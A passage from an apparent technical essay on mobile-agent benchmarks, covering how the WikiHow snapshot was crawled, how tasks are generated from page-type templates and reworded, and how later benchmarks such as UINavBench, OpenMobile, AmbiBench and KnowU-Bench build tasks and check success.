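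A variant called the Metropolis–Hastings random walk removes the bias during the walk. From a node with *kᵤ* links, the walker picks a neighbour at random and moves there with probability min(1, *kᵤ*/*kᵥ*), where *kᵥ* is the neighbour's number of links. If it is at a node with two links and picks one with ten, it moves a fifth of the time. On Facebook, this method gave an average of 95.2 friends with no further correction.

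Random walks are better than breadth-first crawls for estimating what a typical page is like, but they are a poor way to build a snapshot, because a walk may store one article from a list of search results and none of the others. A breadth-first crawl stores whole neighbourhoods of linked pages, which are needed for an agent's wrong clicks to lead to a stored page. A builder could combine the two methods by choosing tasks from a random sample and then storing the pages around them.

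Importance-first crawling ranks the queue by an estimate of each page's importance. In *Efficient crawling through URL ordering* (1998), Cho, Garcia-Molina and Page compared several rankings on a stored collection of 179,000 Stanford University pages. They counted a page as important if at least 100 others linked to it, which was true of 1,400 pages. Ranking by PageRank found these pages faster than breadth-first order or ranking by the number of links discovered so far, even though importance was defined by link count. The link-counting crawler tended to stay within a group of pages that linked to each other, while pages with more links from the rest of the site waited in the queue.

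Najork and Wiener preferred breadth-first order to PageRank order for crawling the web because calculating PageRank for 351 million pages took them more than a day, and a crawler would have to repeat the calculation as it found new pages. This objection hardly applies to WikiHow, which has about a thousandth as many articles.

It is less clear whether importance-first crawling would improve the snapshot. When Cho and colleagues repeated their test on a site of about 1,100 pages, every method did worse than random selection at some point in the crawl. Most pages had fewer than ten incoming links, and the number for each page depended heavily on how much its creator liked to link their own pages together. WikiHow is much larger, but its link counts could similarly reflect its page templates more than readers' interest.

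PageRank does offer a better model of browsing than breadth-first order. It equals the share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on each page. With T pages in total, the score of page *p* is

R(*p*) = *d*/T + (1 − *d*) × Σ R(*pᵢ*)/C(*pᵢ*)

The sum covers every page *pᵢ* that links to *p*, and C(*pᵢ*) is the number of links on *pᵢ*. At each step, the surfer jumps to a random page with probability *d*, which Najork and Wiener set to 1/7, and otherwise follows a random link. (Here *d* does not mean depth.) The surfer follows one path at a time and sometimes jumps, much as a WikiHow agent browses and searches. The main difference is that an agent's jumps aren't random. A builder could adapt the model by having the surfer jump only to articles in the tasks' search results.

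A simpler alternative is to crawl outwards from the task articles instead of the home page. If each page had 30 links, storing everything within two links of 150 articles would take at most 139,650 pages, and fewer if the articles link to some of the same pages. This is close to the size of the existing snapshot, but the protection would start at the page the agent reaches by searching. The builder would need some list of articles before choosing the tasks, and should also store the other articles in each list of search results. However, anyone who added tasks would have to extend the crawl.

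Usage logs would be the most direct evidence of what people read, but Najork and Wiener noted that such data are hard to get, and WikiHow's are presumably available only to the company. Logs would also record how people browse, which may differ from how agents do. A builder could instead let a varied group of agents attempt the tasks on the live site and store every page they request. The stored pages would cover those agents well, but a later agent with different habits might request pages that were not stored.

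### Measuring whether the snapshot is sufficient

The most useful figure would be the share of an agent's page requests that the snapshot can't serve. Even a low rate could affect many episodes. If one request in 100 failed, independently of the others, failures would occur in about 5% of episodes with five requests and 14% of those with 15. The rate should be reported separately for each agent, because agents that browse widely lose more from missing pages than agents that search again do.

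Researchers could also count the links on stored pages that lead to missing pages, as in the ten-page example. This requires no agent, only the stored pages, which the Shanghai team released with the task set. Counting links in the articles used in the tasks would be more informative than counting them across the whole snapshot, because agents reach those articles after a search.

Another check would be to take a random walk on the live site and record how many of the visited pages are in the snapshot. Henzinger, Heydon and colleagues, in *Measuring Index Quality using Random Walks on the Web*, used random walks similarly to compare the quality of search engines' collections. For WikiHow, the walk should sometimes start from search results. Pages published after the summer 2022 crawl would have to be excluded, or the result would reflect the snapshot's age as well as its coverage.

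None of these figures would measure how much the missing pages change the scores. To measure this, researchers could run the same agents on snapshots of different sizes and see where the success rate levels off. Fetterly and colleagues did something similar for web search. They crawled 696 million addresses in breadth-first order and tested the search results for 7,248 real queries at 29 points during the crawl. The quality of the results stopped improving much at about 225 million addresses.

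That is roughly a third of the crawl, close to WikiHow's 30%, but the similarity is weak evidence about WikiHow. The 696 million addresses were only part of the web, and a web search, unlike a WikiHow task, can often succeed with any of several good pages. The scoring also caused part of the levelling off, because it counted unjudged pages as irrelevant. In a test on WikiHow, a smaller snapshot would also make searches easier, so scores could rise even as more links fail. Researchers would need to report failed requests alongside the success rates.

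Zhang and colleagues report the number of pages, the crawl dates and the download order, but not the rate of failed requests, the number of broken links or any comparison between snapshots of different sizes. Their claim that the stored pages are sufficient is plausible for agents that stay close to the correct route, but it remains an assumption for agents that wander from an article they found by searching.

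## Generating tasks from page types

Zhang and colleagues wanted thousands of tasks, and writing them by hand is slow, so they had a program generate them from the pages stored in the snapshot. This works because WikiHow has hundreds of thousands of articles but only a few types of page. An instruction that makes sense for one article, such as opening its author's page, makes sense for most others.

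### Templates and slots

For the first version, in 2023, the team sorted most of the app's pages into four types: search results, articles, author pages and category pages. The list of all categories and the page about WikiHow itself fell outside these types. The team then wrote task templates for reaching all these pages. A task template is a task definition with blanks, called slots, for details such as an article's title or an author's name. AndroidWorld also uses templates, with randomly generated values in the slots.

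The name of a WikiHow template gives its start and its target. In article2author, the agent starts on an article and must open its author's page, while author2article goes in the opposite direction. The later version of the task set has 16 templates:

| The agent starts on | Templates |
|---|---|
| The home page | home2search |
| Search results | search2article |
| An author page | author2article |
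| A category page | category2article |
| An article, and must open another page | article2author, article2category, article2about |
| An article, and must use something on it | article2reference, article2rate_yes, article2rate_no, article2share, article2bookmark |
| An article, and must answer a question | article2steps, article2ingredients, article2needed_items, article2summary |

A filled template becomes a definition file, a text file that Mobile-Env loads before the episode. The file is separate from the platform's own code, so a builder can add tasks without reprogramming anything. It holds:

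- setup steps, such as installing the app and opening it
- a task description, which states the whole goal
- step instructions, which the agent receives as it progresses
- rewards, the numbers that the agent earns for reaching a target
- signals to watch for, such as a certain title on the screen, which trigger the next instruction, a reward or the end of the episode

The table shows a simplified version of article2author. Ann is the author from the invented ten-page site in the previous section.

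| Part | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Install WikiHow and open it at the home page | The same |
| Instruction | Access the author page of {author} | Access the author page of Ann |
| Signal | The screen shows {author}'s author page | The screen shows Ann's author page |
| When the signal appears | Give a reward, then show the next instruction or end the episode | The same |

The slot {author} occurs in both the instruction and the signal, so filling it once produces a request and a matching way to check it. A program can therefore generate scorable tasks with no person involved. But a mistake in a template affects every task made from it. If the signal were just Ann's name, for example, the agent would pass every such task before clicking anything, because her name also appears on her articles.

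### Joining templates into a chain

Most WikiHow tasks are chains of filled templates, in which each stage starts where the last one ended. After a stage that ends on page *u*, the generator can add a stage with target page *v* only if G, defined in the previous section, has a link (*u*, *v*). If the next target is an element such as a share button, it must be on *u* itself.

The procedure can be written as follows:

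```
repeat until there are enough tasks:
    choose a chain, such as home2search, search2article, article2author
    for each template in the chain:
        fill its slots with titles or names from the stored pages
        if the page where the previous stage ended neither contains
        the target nor links to it:
            discard these values and try others
    join the filled templates in order
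```

With about 100,000 articles to choose from, a program that picked values at random would almost never pick an article linked from the current page. A practical program would look up the links on that page and choose among them.

Here is a complete chain for the ten-page site, assuming that the crawler stored every page:

| Template | Instruction | Why the generator can add it |
|---|---|---|
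| home2search | Search for an article to learn how to hide gauges | The home page has a search button |
| search2article | Access the article "How to Hide Gauges" | The search results list it |
| article2author | Access the author page of Ann | The article links to Ann |
| author2article | Access the article "How to Tie a Scarf" | Ann's page links to it |

The generator would reject "How to Boil Eggs" as the last target because Ann's page doesn't link to it. If it worked from the seven-page snapshot, it couldn't produce this chain at all, because the crawler never stored Ann's page. An incomplete crawl therefore affects the choice of tasks as well as the agent's clicks, since the generator can't create tasks that lead through missing pages. Someone looking at the finished set wouldn't notice that these tasks were missing.

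The joining rule is least reliable at the second stage, between the search and the article, because a program can check a stored article's links in advance but cannot check every search an agent might type.

### From 5,522 tasks to 150

The 2023 generator produced 5,522 tasks. The team sampled 178 of them, checked those by hand, and tested models on 70 to save money. The 5,522 figure is a poor measure of the benchmark's variety because the search2article template alone could yield a task for each of the roughly 100,000 stored articles. The manual check covered about 3% of the generated tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about the rest.

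None of these early tasks required a written answer. The platform could not receive one until version 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues released on June 30, 2023. In the task set's change log, Zhang (2023) dates both the question-answering tasks and a new selection of tasks for testing to December 18 of that year. The checked set grew to 577 tasks. The team used only 150 of these for testing, again because of cost, and the results from 2024 cover those 150.

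The old and new results are not comparable. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, completed 84% of the 70 tasks in June 2023, while the GPT-3.5 chat model completed 37.33% of the 150 tasks in 2024. The agent's prompt also changed between the two tests, so the new tasks may explain only part of the fall.

The 150 tasks follow 13 chains. The table leaves out the opening search, which they all share:

| After the search, the agent must | Stages | Tasks | Group |
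|---|---|---|---|
| Open an article | 2 | 25 | Cross-page |
| Open an article, then the about page | 3 | 18 | Cross-page |
| Open an article, then its category, and in some tasks another article | 3 or 4 | 9 | Cross-page |
| Open an article, then its author's page, and in some tasks another article | 3 or 4 | 7 | Cross-page |
| Open an article and bookmark it | 3 | 13 | In-page |
| Open an article and share it | 3 | 11 | In-page |
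| Open an article and check its reference list | 3 | 11 | In-page |
| Open an article and rate it "yes" | 3 | 10 | In-page |
| Open an article and rate it "no" | 3 | 6 | In-page |
| Answer a question about the steps | 2 | 15 | Question answering |
| Answer a question about the items needed | 2 | 10 | Question answering |
| Answer a question that calls for a summary | 2 | 10 | Question answering |
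| Answer a question about the ingredients | 2 | 5 | Question answering |

This gives 59 cross-page tasks, 51 in-page tasks and 40 question-answering tasks. The developers report an average of 2.68 stages per task. The highest average possible from the table is 2.67, which requires every author and category task to include the optional fourth stage, so nearly all of them probably do. The builder chooses the proportions, and they can affect which of two models ranks higher.

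In the question-answering tasks, the slots hold a question and a reference answer. The generator could not get either from a link, so the team took them from two existing datasets built from WikiHow articles. wikihow-lists supplied the questions about steps, ingredients and needed items, and WikiHowNFQA supplied those that call for a summary. These chains have no separate stage for opening an article, so the agent apparently has to choose one from the search results.

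Borrowing the questions saved the team from writing 40 reference answers, but it has two drawbacks. A model may have seen the datasets or the articles in training and answer from memory, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The datasets and the snapshot may also contain different versions of an article. If one version has a step that the other lacks, an agent that reads the stored page correctly could give an answer that doesn't match the reference.

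### Why 150 tasks are fewer than 150 tests

Two tasks from the same template differ only in their titles and names, so an agent that fails one will often fail the other for the same reason. For example, almost every model failed at rating an article, whether positively or negatively, and at finding an article from an author page or a category page. All four templates require a lot of scrolling, because the rating buttons are at the bottom of the article and the other two templates involve long lists.

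These templates occur in up to 32 of the 150 tasks, so a model could gain as much as 21 percentage points just by learning to keep scrolling. An agent could also discover a shortcut that works in all 16 rating tasks. The link to an article's reference list jumps almost to the bottom of the page, close to the rating buttons.

A standard formula for grouped samples gives an idea of how much information is lost:

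*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the average group size, weighted toward larger groups, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. *n*eff is the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. For the 13 WikiHow chains, *m* is about 13.8. If ρ were 0.1, the 150 tasks would be equivalent to about 66 independent ones, and if it were 0.3, about 31. For a success rate near 45%, the margin of error would be about 8 points with 150 independent tasks but 12 points with 66.

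The true correlation is unknown and may vary between models. The correction also depends on the question. Testing more articles gives a more precise estimate of how well an agent performs these 13 chains. But someone who treats the chains as a sample of what people do in an app has only 13 examples, however many articles they test.

The chains aren't independent of each other either, because they share their opening. The chance of completing a task with *k* stages is

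P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where *pᵢ* is the chance of completing stage *i* after completing the earlier ones. Suppose an agent completes each stage 90% of the time. It will finish 81% of two-stage tasks, 73% of three-stage tasks and 66% of four-stage tasks. If its success at searching falls to 60% and nothing else changes, those figures become 54%, 49% and 44%. Every chain loses a third of its successes, including those meant to test sharing or bookmarking.

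Searching and opening the first article account for 260 of the roughly 400 stages in the set, so about two-thirds of the stages test the same two skills. An agent that gets lost during the search isn't tested on bookmarking an article.

The reverse can also happen. In a 2023 episode, ChatGPT had to check the reference list of "How to Address a Letter to England". It searched correctly and opened the article with its second action, then clicked the same reference link for the last nine of its 15 steps. The success rate is the same as if it had never found the search button.

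Zhang and colleagues report results for each template in the 2024 tests, which makes such differences visible. A benchmark builder could also start some episodes on an article page, so that the agent attempts the later stages even if it cannot search. Those episodes would no longer resemble a complete visit to the app.

### Goals that links cannot express

A generator that works from page types can produce only goals that correspond to a page, a button or a stored answer. It can produce a task that names the article "How to Cook Filet Mignon", but not one that asks for a dinner that takes half an hour and needs no oven. The second task has no single target page, so the builder would need to know which articles qualify to score it. The 110 tasks without a question therefore give the agent the exact name of each article it must open, which tests whether it can follow directions but hardly tests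 whether it can choose which articles to open.

The joining rule also ensures only that a route exists, not that anyone would want to take it. In the ruby rose hair task, for example, the agent must go from the article to the about page. Few people looking for a hairstyle would do this, yet 18 of the 150 tasks end on the about page. Other chains are more natural, such as the one from "How to Buy Stocks (for Beginners)" to "How to Research a Stock", which a new investor might follow. The generator has no way to separate the two cases, because the pages are properly linked in both.

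How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An agent that can carry out an arbitrary series of steps can probably carry out a sensible one, so the odd chains are still a fair test of how well it operates the app. They may also prevent a model from guessing the next step without reading the instruction. But they make the success rate a poor estimate of how often the agent would help real WikiHow users, since nobody chose the mix of tasks to match what users do. AppSim-Bench probably reflects real use better, because its tasks grew out of volunteers' examples of everyday phone use.

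### Tasks from an expert taxonomy

A builder can also start from the abilities the test should measure instead of from an app's pages. For *UINavBench*, a team at Apple worked with experts in human–computer interaction, digital agents, robotics and AI safety on a taxonomy that classifies tasks by what they require of an agent. Its categories include planning, visual perception, variety of actions, and memory and knowledge. To test memory and knowledge, for example, a task may require the agent to recall something from an earlier screen, be familiar with an app's unusual design, or know facts from outside the phone.

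The team then wrote 116 tasks for 36 apps and ran them on physical iOS devices. In 2025, the best agent completed 40% of the tasks.

Classifying tasks shows which kinds a benchmark lacks. The Apple team sorted its tasks by the user's intent into navigation, search, data entry and "assistance", which means changing content or settings. By this scheme, the WikiHow tasks are mostly navigation and search. Bookmarking and sharing count as assistance, but the agent enters no data apart from search terms. A program that reads WikiHow's pages would not find this gap, because WikiHow has little for a reader to fill in.

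Practical limits determine which tasks from a taxonomy a benchmark can include. UINavBench leaves out tasks that involve payments, a camera or motion sensor, or other hardware such as a robot vacuum cleaner. The team also had to undo lasting changes after each episode. Resetting the device is enough to remove an alarm, but if the agent follows a podcast, a program must go back into the app and unfollow it. Some effects would add up over many runs. Playing a song on a streaming service, for example, can make it look more popular than it is.

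The resulting tasks are spread unevenly across app categories. If a task counts once for each app it uses, productivity and utility apps account for 84 of 145 uses, or 58%. Health and photo apps account for two uses each, too few to give a reliable success rate for either category. Many of the apps are Apple's own, such as Notes, Calendar and Reminders.

Hand-written tasks also need hand-written checks. For each task, the Apple team combined rules about the text on the screen with questions to a model that can read images. They adjusted each check until it agreed with human judgment on five attempts by people, some successful and some failed. This is a sensible safeguard, but agents can fail in ways that people don't, and five attempts can't cover them all. Someone also has to repeat this work for every new task, whereas a WikiHow template needs it only once.

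### Tasks from exploring an app

A language model can write tasks much faster than experts can, and from a wider range of ideas than a list of page types allows. But it tends to suggest vague or impossible tasks if it works only from an app's description. In *OpenMobile*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore have a program explore the app first. They use the tasks to train agents, but a benchmark builder could generate test tasks in the same way.

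The program begins with random walks, tapping its way through an app and recording each screen. Different walks often reach the same screen, so the program groups screenshots that look alike and connects the walks at those points. A model that reads images then describes what each element on a screen does. The result is a memory

M = (S, N, F)

in which S is the set of distinct screens, N(*s*) is the set of screens directly before or after screen *s*, and F(*s*) is the list of things a user can do on *s*.

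The model writes each task from one screen, the functions of neighbouring screens and a selection of related functions from distant parts of the app. Cheng and colleagues call the neighbouring functions short-term memory and the distant ones long-term memory. In a calendar app, for example, the model might receive the screen for creating an event, the reminder settings one tap away and the search function from elsewhere in the app. It could then write a task to find a dentist's appointment and add a follow-up with the same reminder. Finally, a model filters out poor instructions and the program removes near-duplicates. This produced about 2,800 instructions for 20 apps.

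The short-term memory resembles the WikiHow joining rule because both combine things that are one step apart. The long-term memory also allows combinations of things that aren't linked, which are often what a user wants. But the WikiHow rule guarantees that a route exists, while a model may combine functions that don't work together.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the shared memory improves the tasks by comparing OpenMobile with a version that used the same prompt but showed the model only one exploration path. People compared 50 pairs of instructions and found the OpenMobile instruction more complex in 13 pairs, less complex in six, and equally complex in the rest. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. They rated the two instructions equally sound in 45 of the 50 pairs. Agents trained on 1,500 recorded episodes from OpenMobile completed 48.3%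 of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 45.3% for agents trained on the same number from the other version. On this evidence, the shared memory probably helps slightly.

The larger problem for a benchmark is that the pipeline produces instructions and demonstrations but no success checks. A WikiHow template supplies a check with each task, but a model-written task, such as requesting a follow-up appointment, needs a new check. The tasks are also limited to functions that the random walks reached. UINavBench argues that when language models supply a benchmark's tasks, they may favour tasks they already know about, which could make the test too easy for similar models.

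Generated training tasks can also be too similar to the test tasks. Cheng and colleagues built their training tasks in AndroidWorld's own apps, without using its test instructions. Only 3.5% of the training instructions scored above 0.7 on a measure of how similar in meaning they were to the test instructions. Removing the 10% most similar to the test instructions barely lowered the trained agent's score, but removing the most similar 40% lowered it clearly more than removing the same number at random.

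The researchers attribute this to the loss of basic functions, such as setting an event's date, from the training data. That is plausible, and their agents also improved on two other benchmarks, one of which used unfamiliar apps. But instructions that resemble the test involve the same functions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of learning an app from that of practising for its test.

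The problem would be more severe for WikiHow, where thousands of generated tasks share templates with the 150 test tasks. An agent trained on the other tasks would have practised every chain in the test, and only the titles and names would differ. To test trained agents meaningfully, a builder would have to reserve whole templates for testing, but there are only 16 templates, so few could be reserved.

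## How instructions are worded and revealed

The task generator puts words from an article's title into the instruction, and the rebuilt search engine looks articles up by title, so an agent can complete the first stage of a WikiHow task by copying words from the instruction. If the instruction is to search for an article on how to hide gauges, a program that can't interpret English could delete the instruction's fixed opening, type "hide gauges", and click the result that matches the title in the next instruction. Such a program would probably complete most of the 25 tasks that end at that stage.

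The share of the title's words that also occur in the instruction gives a rough measure of the problem:

overlap = |W(instruction) ∩ W(title)| / |W(title)|

W is the set of words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "how" and "to". For the template wording above, the overlap is 1. If the instruction asks how to "conceal" gauges, the overlap is 1/2, and the agent must either come up with "hide" itself or rely on "gauges" alone, which may not be enough.

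Zhang and colleagues considered the template wording too simple to test whether a model understands instructions. It could also be clumsy. Four of the 20 WikiHow instructions in their open-world set repeat a phrase, as in "learn how to how to behave yourself". The program had presumably inserted a title beginning with "How to" after the same words in the template.

### Rewriting by people, ChatGPT and patterns

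The team had several colleagues and ChatGPT reword the instructions, with each person writing two or three new versions of every instruction. The team then read all the results and turned expressions that would suit any topic into sentence patterns. Each pattern has alternative phrases, called branches, and a slot for keywords. During an episode, the harness replaces the template wording with a randomly chosen rewritten instruction or pattern.

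This is one of about 30 patterns for the opening search:

| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Request | "Give me", "Search for" or "Search me" |
| Object | "a guide", "a tutorial", "some suggestion" or "some tips" |
| Link to the slot | "for" |
| Slot | A verb phrase in the "-ing" form |

If the harness picks "Give me" and "some tips", and the keywords are "hide gauges", it identifies "hide" as a verb, changes it to "hiding", and produces "Give me some tips for hiding gauges". The pattern has 3 × 4 = 12 possible wordings, including the ungrammatical "Search me some suggestion for hiding gauges". Another pattern starts with "I don't to know how to", which is clearly a typing error. These errors are the same for every topic, unlike the mistakes real users make.

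The patterns vary only the words around the slot. "Hiding gauges" still contains both of the title's distinctive words, and many search engines treat "hiding" and "hide" as the same word. An agent can still copy its search terms, although it has to find them in a less predictable sentence. Replacing "hide" with "conceal" makes copying harder, but it leaves "gauges", the rarer and probably more useful search term.

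Some patterns also change what the user seems to want. A literal reader could answer "Is it possible to hide gauges?" with "yes", but the task requires a search. The later stages of the task description usually make this clear, so the agent has to use them to interpret the first sentence. This is a fair test of understanding, but it tests a different skill from finding synonyms.

### What random wording costs

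Because the harness picks the wording during the episode, two agents can receive different instructions for the same task. Suppose the wording decides the outcome of 30 of the 150 tasks, each with an even chance. An agent's total would then typically vary by about 2.7 tasks, or 1.8 percentage points, between runs. The difference between two agents would typically vary by about 2.6 points if their wordings were drawn separately. LLaMA-3-70B's lead over GPT-4 on these tasks was only four points, and the team ran each experiment once because of the cost.

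A builder can avoid this by drawing the wording once and storing it with the task. Every agent then gets the same sentence, but the score depends on one arbitrary choice per task. A builder with a larger budget would do better to run each task with several stored wordings, which would also show how sensitive each agent is to the wording.

Vague wording is harder to fix. Four of the nine patterns for opening an article refer to it only by a keyword. In one worked example in the agent's prompt, the task description refers to "How to Do Ruby Rose Hair" as the article regarding "ruby". On its own, "ruby" could also mean a gemstone or a programming language. The preceding search narrows the choice, but several results may still fit. If *m* articles fit equally well, an agent that picks one at random has a 1/*m* chance of success, because the success check accepts only one title.

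So an agent can follow the instruction correctly and still fail. The generator could reduce this risk by rejecting a keyword that matches more than one title in the search results, but this check would miss articles that a person might consider relevant even though their titles don't contain the keyword.

### Did the new wording make the test harder?

Scores fell sharply after the rewriting. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT had completed 89% and 84% of the tasks in June 2023, but gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a later chat model from the same family, completed only 37% in February 2024. Several other things had also changed:

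| | June 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Templates | Rewritten instructions and patterns |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 |
| Tasks | 70 navigation tasks | 59 cross-page, 51 in-page and 40 question-answering tasks |
| Commands | CLICK, INPUT and SCROLL | The same, plus ANSWER and GOBACK |
| Prompt | Original version | Revised version |

On the cross-page tasks, which most closely match the earlier set, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 completed 23 of 59 (39%), so the new task types don't explain the fall. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since this score is about 45 points below ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of roughly 15.

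The 59 tasks may still have been harder to carry out. Sixteen of them pass through an author or category page, where agents often failed to scroll far enough. But even if the model failed all 16, it completed only 23 of the other 43 (53%). Something else must have made those 43 harder, and the new wording is a plausible cause.

A builder can also change a score by several points by changing the prompt, without changing the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same GPT-3.5 model its worked examples in a single message instead of as a conversation, its overall success rate fell from 37.33% to 28.67%. Its success rate on cross-page tasks rose slightly, from 38.98% to 40.68%, so this change can't account for the fall from 2023.

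The comparison is therefore consistent with a large effect of wording, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect. A direct test would be simple because the rewriting happens in a separate layer of code. A researcher could switch it off and run the same model on the same 150 tasks with the original wording. The informative tasks would be those the model completes under only one wording. The team's published comparisons vary the model, the worked examples and the prompt format, but not the wording.

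### Instructions that arrive in stages

WikiHow agents also receive new instructions during an episode. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single instruction covering every detail is long and unnatural, because people often work out what they want as they go. In one example, the user first asks how to hide ear gauges, then suggests an article, and finally wants to share it with another app. The agent earns a reward for each stage it completes, but the episode counts as a success only if the agent completes the last stage.

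The instructions only partly imitate a changing mind. The prompt describes the whole task from the start, and each later instruction restates one stage of it. Since the harness picks the wording at random each time, the restatement can be more precise than the original. In the ruby rose hair example, the task description mentions only "ruby", but once the search results appear, the new instruction contains the article's full title. The agent can then look for matching text and no longer has to choose between articles.

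The title may also make up for a poor search. In the filet mignon episode, for instance, GPT-4 could have searched for the exact title in its instruction, which contained all the words necessary to find the article. Five of the nine instruction patterns for opening an article include the full title, so the second stage often restores the word overlap that the rewriting removed from the first.

A new instruction is also feedback. When it appears, the agent can infer that the previous stage is complete, and if it doesn't appear after a click, the agent has reason to suspect a mistake. An assistant that receives only one request gets no such signal. But an agent that receives several instructions has to notice when its goal changes. In the episodes the team examined, the instruct version of GPT-3.5 was more likely than the chat version to ignore the latest instruction and keep pursuing an old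 goal.

### Withholding information on purpose

An agent doing a WikiHow task can't ask which article the user means. Two benchmarks from 2026 add a simulated user, a language model that is given the user's goal and answers the agent's questions.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, start from a list of everything the user wants and remove information from the instruction step by step. Their 240 tasks cover 25 apps and four levels of clarity, which they illustrate with a McDonald's order:

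| Level | What the instruction contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Every requirement and the steps on the screen | Find the Filet-O-Fish Meal in the menu, select a medium Coke Zero, then find the option for no ice, and so on |
| Standard | Every requirement, but no steps | Buy a Filet-O-Fish Meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice |
| Incomplete | The main item, with details missing | Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal |
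| Ambiguous | Only a general category | Order a hamburger meal |

If U is the set of requirements and S is the set that the instruction states, the missing information is

G = U \ S

that is, the requirements in U that are not in S. At the first two levels, G is empty. At the other two, the researchers make sure that each missing detail differs from the app's default. If the app normally adds a Coke, for example, the user wants a Coke Zero, so an agent can't succeed just by leaving the settings alone.

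The simulated user reveals missing requirements only at the two lower levels, and only when the agent asks about them. If the agent asks about something for which the user has no requirement, the user replies that it has no preference. It refuses to help with decisions such as whether to click a button.

A model judge scores the agent's questions in two ways. The information gain is the share of G that the agent recovers through valid questions. The compliance rate is the share of its questions that follow the rules. A question breaks the rules if the agent already has the answer, if the agent should decide the matter itself, if it asks the user to choose without giving options, or if it only asks the user to confirm a simple screen action.

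Suppose the agent is told to order a hamburger meal, with the burger, drink and ice left unspecified. It lists the available meals and asks which one the user wants, then asks whether to press the confirm button. The first question recovers one of the three missing requirements, so the information gain is 1/3. Only the first of the two questions is valid, so the compliance rate is 1/2.

The two scores need to be read together because an agent can achieve high compliance by asking very little. Qwen-3-VL-8B had a compliance rate of 88.9% but an information gain of only 2.4%. A version of Fairy, an agent framework that can ask users questions, had the highest information gain, but it still recovered only 17.7% of what it needed to know. Its compliance rate was lower, at 73.7%.

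AutoGLM, a model trained to operate phones, completed 65.2% of the detailed tasks but none of the ambiguous ones. The best version of Fairy completed 26.2% of the incomplete tasks. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ones Fairy had completed, but didn't let it ask questions, it failed all of them.

The researchers conclude that interaction is necessary when instructions leave things out. This is true of their tasks, partly because of how they built them. The missing details always differ from the defaults, so an agent that doesn't ask must guess an unusual choice. The researchers also repeated only tasks that Fairy had already completed, probably fewer than 30, so its score could only stay the same or fall. In everyday use the default is often what the user wants, and an agent that asks less would do better than it does here.

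The comparison between levels also has limits. AutoGLM ran in a harness that gave it no way to ask questions, so its score of zero on ambiguous tasks doesn't show that it would have failed to ask if it could. The levels also don't contain exactly the same tasks. Some goals, such as choosing from whatever shops are nearby, have no detailed version because the user couldn't know the options in advance, so part of the difference in scores between levels may come from the tasks themselves.

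### Preferences hidden in a user's history

In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen and colleagues leave out of the instructions what a familiar assistant might be expected to know. When the user asks for lunch, the agent has to work out their preferred app, diet, budget and payment method. It receives a log of the user's past activity. The simulated user has a profile with the actual preferences, which is hidden from the agent. The agent can look for evidence in the log, ask the user, or do both.

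The benchmark has 42 general tasks with explicit instructions, 86 personalized tasks like the lunch order, and 64 proactive tasks with no request at all. For the personalized tasks, the researchers measure how economically an agent uses its questions:

interaction efficiency = average of *Sᵢ* / max(*cᵢ*, 1)

Here *Sᵢ* is the score on task *i*, between 0 and 1, and *cᵢ* is the number of questions the agent asked. A score of 0.8 stays at 0.8 if the agent asked one question or none, but falls to 0.4 if it asked two. The formula discourages agents from asking the user too many questions, but it also penalises them for a second question that they needed to ask.

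Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall success rate of the 11 models, 60.4%. It completed 34 of the 42 general tasks, or 81%, but only 38 of the 86 personalized ones, or 44.2%. Its average score on the personalized tasks was higher, about 0.79, because it often satisfied some of the user's preferences, but a task counts as a success only if it scores above 0.99.

The general and personalized tasks differ, so the drop could reflect harder apps or longer routes as well as missing information. The researchers' review of Claude's 48 personalized failures makes harder apps or longer routes a less likely explanation. They attributed 32 failures to insufficient clarification, 13 to satisfying only some of the preferences, one to misidentifying a preference, and two to trouble operating the app. In one task, for example, the user wanted to remove clothes they disliked from a shopping cart. The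 log contained too little about their taste in clothes, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking.

Agents that ask more questions don't necessarily complete more tasks. Claude asked an average of 0.4 questions per personalized task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many but completed only about 30% of the tasks. An agent has to recognise which detail is missing, ask for it, and then act on the answer.

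A simulated user also brings back some of the variation that a snapshot removes. Sun and colleagues warn that their simulated user may give inconsistent or invented answers, which could affect the scores for interaction. Two agents may therefore get different answers to the same question, even if the app's screens are identical.

The proactive tasks give the agent the least guidance. It has only the log, the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must decide whether to act, ask for permission or do nothing. Claude failed 20 of the 64 tasks, and in 12 of those failures it acted when it shouldn't have. Doing nothing is sometimes correct, so a passive agent can pass some of these tasks. For this reason, Chen and colleagues report separately how often an agent acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after the user refuses.

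## Deciding whether the goal was reached

A success check should depend on what the agent achieved, not on the steps it took. The builder therefore defines a set G of acceptable states, and the agent succeeds if it brings the phone into one of them. For the instruction "turn on airplane mode", G contains every state in which airplane mode is on, regardless of which app is open or how bright the screen is.

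Android offers at least two routes into G:

| Action | Through quick settings | Through the Settings app |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Swipe down from the top of the screen | Open Settings |
| 2nd | Swipe down again to show more buttons | Tap "Network & internet" |
| 3rd | Tap the airplane button | Tap the airplane-mode switch |

If a person recorded the quick-settings route and an agent takes the other one, trace matching counts none of the agent's actions as correct, even though the setting ends up the same. This is a false failure, where the check rejects an episode that reached the goal. The opposite error, accepting an episode that did not reach the goal, is a false pass.

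Longer tasks can be completed in many more ways. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents in popular Android apps, gives the example of booking a rental car with three search filters. An agent can set the filters in six orders, but a recording contains only one. The wording of a search can vary too. In Google's app store, searching for "Excel" brings up the same app as searching for "Microsoft Excel", but the search text doesn't match.

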